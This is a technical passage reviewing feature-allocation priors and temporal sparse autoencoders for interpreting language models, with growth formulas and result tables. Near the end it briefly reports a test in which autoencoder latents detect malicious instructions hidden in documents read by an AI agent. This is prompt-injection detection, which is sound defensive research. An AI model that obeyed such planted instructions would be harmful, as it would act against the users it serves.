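Suppose "Canada" and "Peru" come from one document, and "cat" and "sing" from another. An edge of length 0.9 connects the root to each document, and an edge of length 0.1 connects each document to each of its tokens. The total length of the edges is 2.2. With α = 2, the expected number of distinct features is 3.2, compared with 4.2 in the ordinary Indian buffet process. On average, two tokens from the same document share 94% of their features, and two from different documents share half, as they would without a tree. For a billion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens each, with the same edge lengths and α = 50, the expected number of distinct features is about 950.

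Miller and colleagues tested the prior on simulated choices among nine famous people: three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. They generated the features from a tree with those three branches, then inferred them from the choices. With the correct tree, the model predicted unseen choices better than the ordinary buffet process until there were 1,000 choices per pair, when the two did about equally well. A tree with the right branches but too little shared length also helped. The ordinary process needed many more features to explain the same choices.

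The method needs a tree that is known in advance. Text can be arranged in a tree of documents, paragraphs and sentences, but this tree doesn't connect two documents about the same subject. A feature that switches on at the edge leading to a document is also on for every token in it, whereas the hierarchical beta process allows a feature to be on for some tokens in a document and off for others.

### Features that become rarer over time

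In an exchangeable model, the number of items with a given feature grows in proportion to the number of items. Di Benedetto, Caron and Teh (2020), in *Non-exchangeable feature allocation models with sublinear growth of the feature sizes*, point out that this is wrong for actors in films, since even a prolific actress can't keep pace with the total number of films. In their model, features arrive over time and then become rarer. The generating rule is:

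1. Draw an infinite random set of features, each with a rate ω and an arrival point θ ≥ 0. The expected number of features per unit of ω and θ is (η/Γ(1 − σ)) · ω^(−1−σ) · e^(−ζω).
2. For item i, compute Yᵢ = i^(ξ/(1+ξ)) and Tᵢ = i^(1/(1+ξ)), with T₀ = 0.
3. Item i can have only the features whose arrival point θ is at most Yᵢ. It has each of these, independently, with probability 1 − exp(−ω(Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁)).

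Here η scales the number of features, σ is the discount, ζ limits how many features have high rates, and ξ ≥ 0 controls how quickly features become rarer. When ξ = 0, Yᵢ and the steps Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁ are always 1, so the items are exchangeable. When ξ is positive, Yᵢ keeps increasing and makes new features available, while the steps shrink and make each existing feature less likely to appear. The two changes balance, so the number of features per item converges to a Poisson distribution with a constant mean.

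The number of items with a given feature then grows only as N^(1/(1+ξ)). For σ > 0, the number of distinct features grows as

N^((ξ+σ)/(ξ+1))

With σ = 0.5 and ξ = 1, the exponent is 0.75 instead of 0.5. If ζ = 1 and the average L0 settles at 50, a billion tokens contain about 750 million distinct features, compared with 3.6 million in the exchangeable example with the same discount. But the share of features that occur on exactly one item approaches σ in both models. Someone who saw that half of all features occur once and assumed exchangeability would therefore predict that the number of features grows as the square root of N, and would greatly underestimate the total.

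Di Benedetto and colleagues compared their model with the three-parameter buffet process on real data. They fitted both models to early items and predicted how often known features would occur in later ones.

| Items | Features | Estimated ξ | Error, new model | Error, buffet process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research preprints | Authors | 0.96 | 7.96 | 13.95 |
| Films | Actors | 0.45 | 21.27 | 36.78 |
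| Amazon film reviews | Words | 0.01 | 142.06 | 142.62 |

The model helps a lot with people, who have limited careers, but not with words, whose counts grow in proportion to the text. Features of a language model may behave more like words, but the estimate of ξ depends only on how many items have the most common feature. For example, a dictionary whose most common latent is active on 79% of a billion tokens would have an estimated ξ of 0.01 even if its rare latents faded quickly.

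### Changing the number of features per token

All the priors so far treat features as independent, so they can't easily explain the BatchTopK dictionary in which some ordinary tokens had more than 80 active latents when the average was probably 32. The restricted Indian buffet process was designed for cases where the number of features per item doesn't follow a Poisson distribution. *Restricting exchangeable nonparametric distributions* (2012) introduced the approach, and *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Williamson, 2015) shows that it allows any distribution for this number.

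The restricted version draws the feature frequencies as usual. For each item, it then draws a number J from a chosen distribution g and selects a set of J features. The probability of a set is proportional to the product of πₖ/(1 − πₖ) over its members. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (2017) notes that this makes the features correlated. For example, if J is fixed, an item that has one feature can have only J − 1 others.

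With J always equal to k, this is a natural prior for TopK, except that common latents are more likely to be active than rare ones. A wide g could reproduce the spread of L0 under BatchTopK. The restriction multiplies the frequencies of rare features by about the same factor, so the number of distinct features still grows as ln N, or as N^σ with a discount. The tokens also remain exchangeable. The prior draws J independently for each token, so it can't represent a passage in which many tokens in a row have unusually many features.

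A recent model by Flores and colleagues could represent such a passage. In its basic form, the log odds that item i has feature k are φᵢ + δₖ, where δₖ measures how common the feature is. The item effect φᵢ is similar for similar items, and an extension lets effects change over time. Raising φᵢ makes every feature more likely, much as AdaptiveK allows a complex text more latents. But the similarity between items affects how many features they have, not which ones. The model also takes the total number of features as given.

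The table collects the predictions for one billion tokens, with an average L0 of 50 and no discount.

| Prior | What it allows | Growth | Distinct features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buffet process | Neither order nor groups matter | ln N | 1,065 |
| Hierarchical, bursts of 100 | Documents differ | ln N | 835 |
| Markov, runs of 100 | Features persist | ln N | 230 |
| Distance-dependent, weights fall to 0 | Nearby tokens share more features | N | 500 million |
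| Distance-dependent, weights level off at 0.001 | Nearby tokens share more features | ln N | 460,000 |
| Phylogenetic, 90% of each path shared within a document | Related tokens share more features | ln N | 950 |
| Restricted | Any distribution of L0 | ln N | About 1,065 |
| Di Benedetto and colleagues, ξ = 1 | Features become rarer | √N · ln N | 30 million |

### Separating what context predicts

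The three autoencoders that use token order each resemble one of these priors. The papers relate their designs mainly to linguistics, neuroscience and signal processing, so the pairings below come from comparing the formulas.

Temporal Feature Analysis, by Lubana and colleagues, splits each activation into two parts that share one dictionary. An attention layer computes the first, predictable part as a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens. A standard encoder with TopK or BatchTopK then represents the remaining, novel part. The loss is the squared error of the sum, with a sparsity constraint on the novel part only. Lubana and colleagues assume independence over time for the novel part but not for the whole code, and acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong.

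The model was trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. It explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for BatchTopK. The predictable part accounted for 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length, but alone it explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part alone explained about 65%. Variance measures only differences from the average activation, so much of the predictable part's length may be this average, which requires no context to predict. The predictable part is also not a true forecast, because the attention layer uses the current activation to select which earlier tokens to use.

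The predictable part contains information that the codes of standard autoencoders represent poorly. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike if the tokens came from the same event, while the novel codes and those from standard autoencoders showed little of this pattern. In conversations, the predictable codes also separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. Another test used random walks on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words. The predictable codes recovered the graph's layout, but editing them changed the language model's next word as expected for only four of nine nodes.

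Training was less reliable than for a standard autoencoder. On Llama, the novel part often took over and made the predictable part useless until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated.

Lubana and colleagues compare their design to a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state of a system and then corrects the prediction with new data. The distance-dependent Indian buffet process is the closest of the buffet priors. In that prior, a token copies features from earlier tokens, with probabilities that depend on distance, and adds some new ones. Temporal Feature Analysis replaces these probabilities with attention weights learned from content. But its "novel" part is only what was not predicted from context. That part can use any latent in a fixed dictionary, including one that has been active thousands of times,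 so it can't be used to count new features.

### Rewarding agreement between neighbors

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* divides the dictionary in advance. The first 20% of latents are for high-level features, such as the subject of a text, and the rest are for local ones, such as parts of speech. The high-level latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves as well as together with the others, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. A contrastive loss then encourages them to behave alike on adjacent tokens. For n pairs of adjacent tokens in a batch, let uᵢ be the high-level code of the later token in pair i and wᵢ that of the earlier one. The loss for the pair includes

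−ln [exp(s(uᵢ, wᵢ)) / (exp(s(uᵢ, w₁)) + … + exp(s(uᵢ, wₙ)))]

where s is the cosine similarity. A second term reverses the roles of the two tokens. The numerator rewards similar codes within a pair. The denominator penalizes similarity to other pairs in the batch, so the autoencoder can't satisfy the loss by giving every token the same high-level code.

The experiments used BatchTopK with k = 20 and about 16,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The costs were small:

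| Model | Autoencoder | Variance explained | Latents alive | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 94% | 87% | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 95% | 89% | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 95% | 84% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal | 75% | 78% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 75% | 76% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 76% | 66% | 0.83 |

In return, simple classifiers identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, much better than with the other autoencoders, and they identified parts of speech about as well. The contrast between pairs contributed to this, since replacing it with a plain penalty on differences between neighbors lowered performance on Pythia by 0.07 for subjects and 0.10 for identifying the question. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of its neighbor, improved identification of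 the question by 0.11 but lowered performance on parts of speech by 0.10, so the best way to use context depends on which features a researcher wants to find.

The closest prior is the phylogenetic one with a two-level tree. A feature that switches on above a document is on for all of the document's tokens, like an ideal high-level latent, and one that switches on just above a leaf affects a single token. Any feature in the prior can switch on at either level, whereas the temporal autoencoder assigns each latent to a level before training, and the experimenter chooses the 20% figure. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* later measured how long signals last along the directions of both groups of latents and found no clear separation between the groups.

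### A timescale for each latent

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* lets training decide how long each latent should last. A BatchTopK encoder computes a new activation aⱼ for latent j on each token. The latent also has a state hⱼ, which combines its previous state with the new activation:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. If λⱼ is near 0, the latent follows the current token, as in an ordinary autoencoder. If λⱼ is near 1, it averages over many tokens. The model learns a separate λⱼ between 0 and 0.999 for every latent, and no loss term favors slow or fast latents. The sparsity limit applies only to new activations, so a latent can carry its state forward without counting toward the limit.

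Most latents decayed quickly. On Pythia-160M the median λ was about 0.13, and only one latent in twenty had a λ above roughly 0.44. Larger language models had slower latents, with a median λ of 0.34 for Pythia-12B. Even the slow ones decayed within a short span of text. The highest λ among the example latents for Gemma-2-2B was 0.918, which halves the state every eight tokens.

Slow latents nevertheless carry information about the subject of a text. The researchers joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the current subject. Using the slowest 1% of latents for Gemma, the classifier scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.56 with a random 1% and 0.83 with all latents. When the researchers instead added memory to an already trained BatchTopK autoencoder, with a learned λ for each latent, the slowest 1% gave a score of only about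 0.55, so the latents and their timescales have to develop together.

In another test, Gemma read records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained malicious instructions hidden in a document. Fast latents detected the instructions best when they appeared, but slow latents retained the signal better up to 350 tokens later. With a λ of 0.918, almost none of the original state would remain by then. Unless much slower latents were responsible, the signal must have come mostly from the same latents activating again, which the paper also suggests is part of the explanation.

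The slow latents are harder to explain. On Gemma, explanations scored 0.79 for the slowest 1% and 0.89 for the faster half, and on Pythia they scored 0.84 and 0.93. These scores apply to the new activations, not to the states that the decoder reads, which are much less sparse. The table compares all three designs with standard ones on Gemma-2-2B. Every autoencoder had 16,384 latents and trained on about 500 million tokens. The middle columns show how many nonzero entries the decoder reads per token, and how much variance it explains when limited to the 20 largest.

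| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Entries read | Variance from 20 entries | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 72.9% | 20 | 71.7% | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka | 70.7% | 20 | 69.4% | 0.89 |
| Temporal | 70.2% | 20 | 68.1% | 0.85 |
| Persistent | 72.5% | 560 | 68.9% | 0.85 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 62.3% | 3,678 | 29.4% | 0.78 (novel part) |

Most of the 560 entries are small values left over from earlier activations, so the persistent autoencoder loses less than four percentage points when they are dropped. Temporal Feature Analysis does far worse here than in its own paper, where it matched BatchTopK. It had half as much training data here, and its attention layer adds about a billion parameters, so it may have needed longer training. Even with longer training, its dense predictable part would make it hard to list the active features.

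Memory seems to contribute little to reconstruction. In the earlier test, adding the previous token's latents to a standard BatchTopK reconstruction removed only 0.9% of the remaining error on Pythia and 0.4% on Gemma. The main argument for using context is therefore that it helps organize the latents.

The persistent autoencoder most resembles the Markov buffet process. Both give each feature its own persistence and favor continuing a feature over starting one. In the Markov process a feature stays fully on until it switches off, while a state in the autoencoder fades. Both also let each feature evolve separately, which leaves out relationships between features in text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found groups of latents for topics such as sports or clinical studies that were active near each other far more often than expected by chance. When a new document continued the subject of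 the previous one, the latents usually active near a given latent responded to the subject more strongly than that latent did.

### Inference at scale and dictionary size

None of these priors has an inference method that would work for a large dictionary. Gershman and colleagues and Miller and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, the class of methods that includes Gibbs sampling. In the phylogenetic model, updating one column takes time proportional to the number of items, plus the same amount again for every cell that changes. This is manageable for a data set of nine famous people, but the persistent autoencoder's training data would fill a table of 8 trillion cells. Di Benedetto and colleagues used at most 10,000 items, and their sampler assumes it is already known which items have which features. Flores and colleagues describe poor scaling to large data sets as a major limitation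 of standard feature allocation methods.

The autoencoders, by contrast, can process hundreds of millions of tokens, but the experimenter must set the dictionary size before training, as with the earlier designs. Learning a timescale for each latent doesn't remove the need to choose that size.

One could combine the two approaches by training a persistent autoencoder and then fitting a prior to its table of new activations, with the documents and token order intact. This would avoid the slow search for features and leave only a few parameters to estimate. For the hierarchical beta process, the main inputs would be how many documents each latent is active in and how many times it is active in each. Fitting d separately to common and rare latents would show whether rare ones come in larger bursts. The column totals used by the ordinary buffet process don't contain this information.
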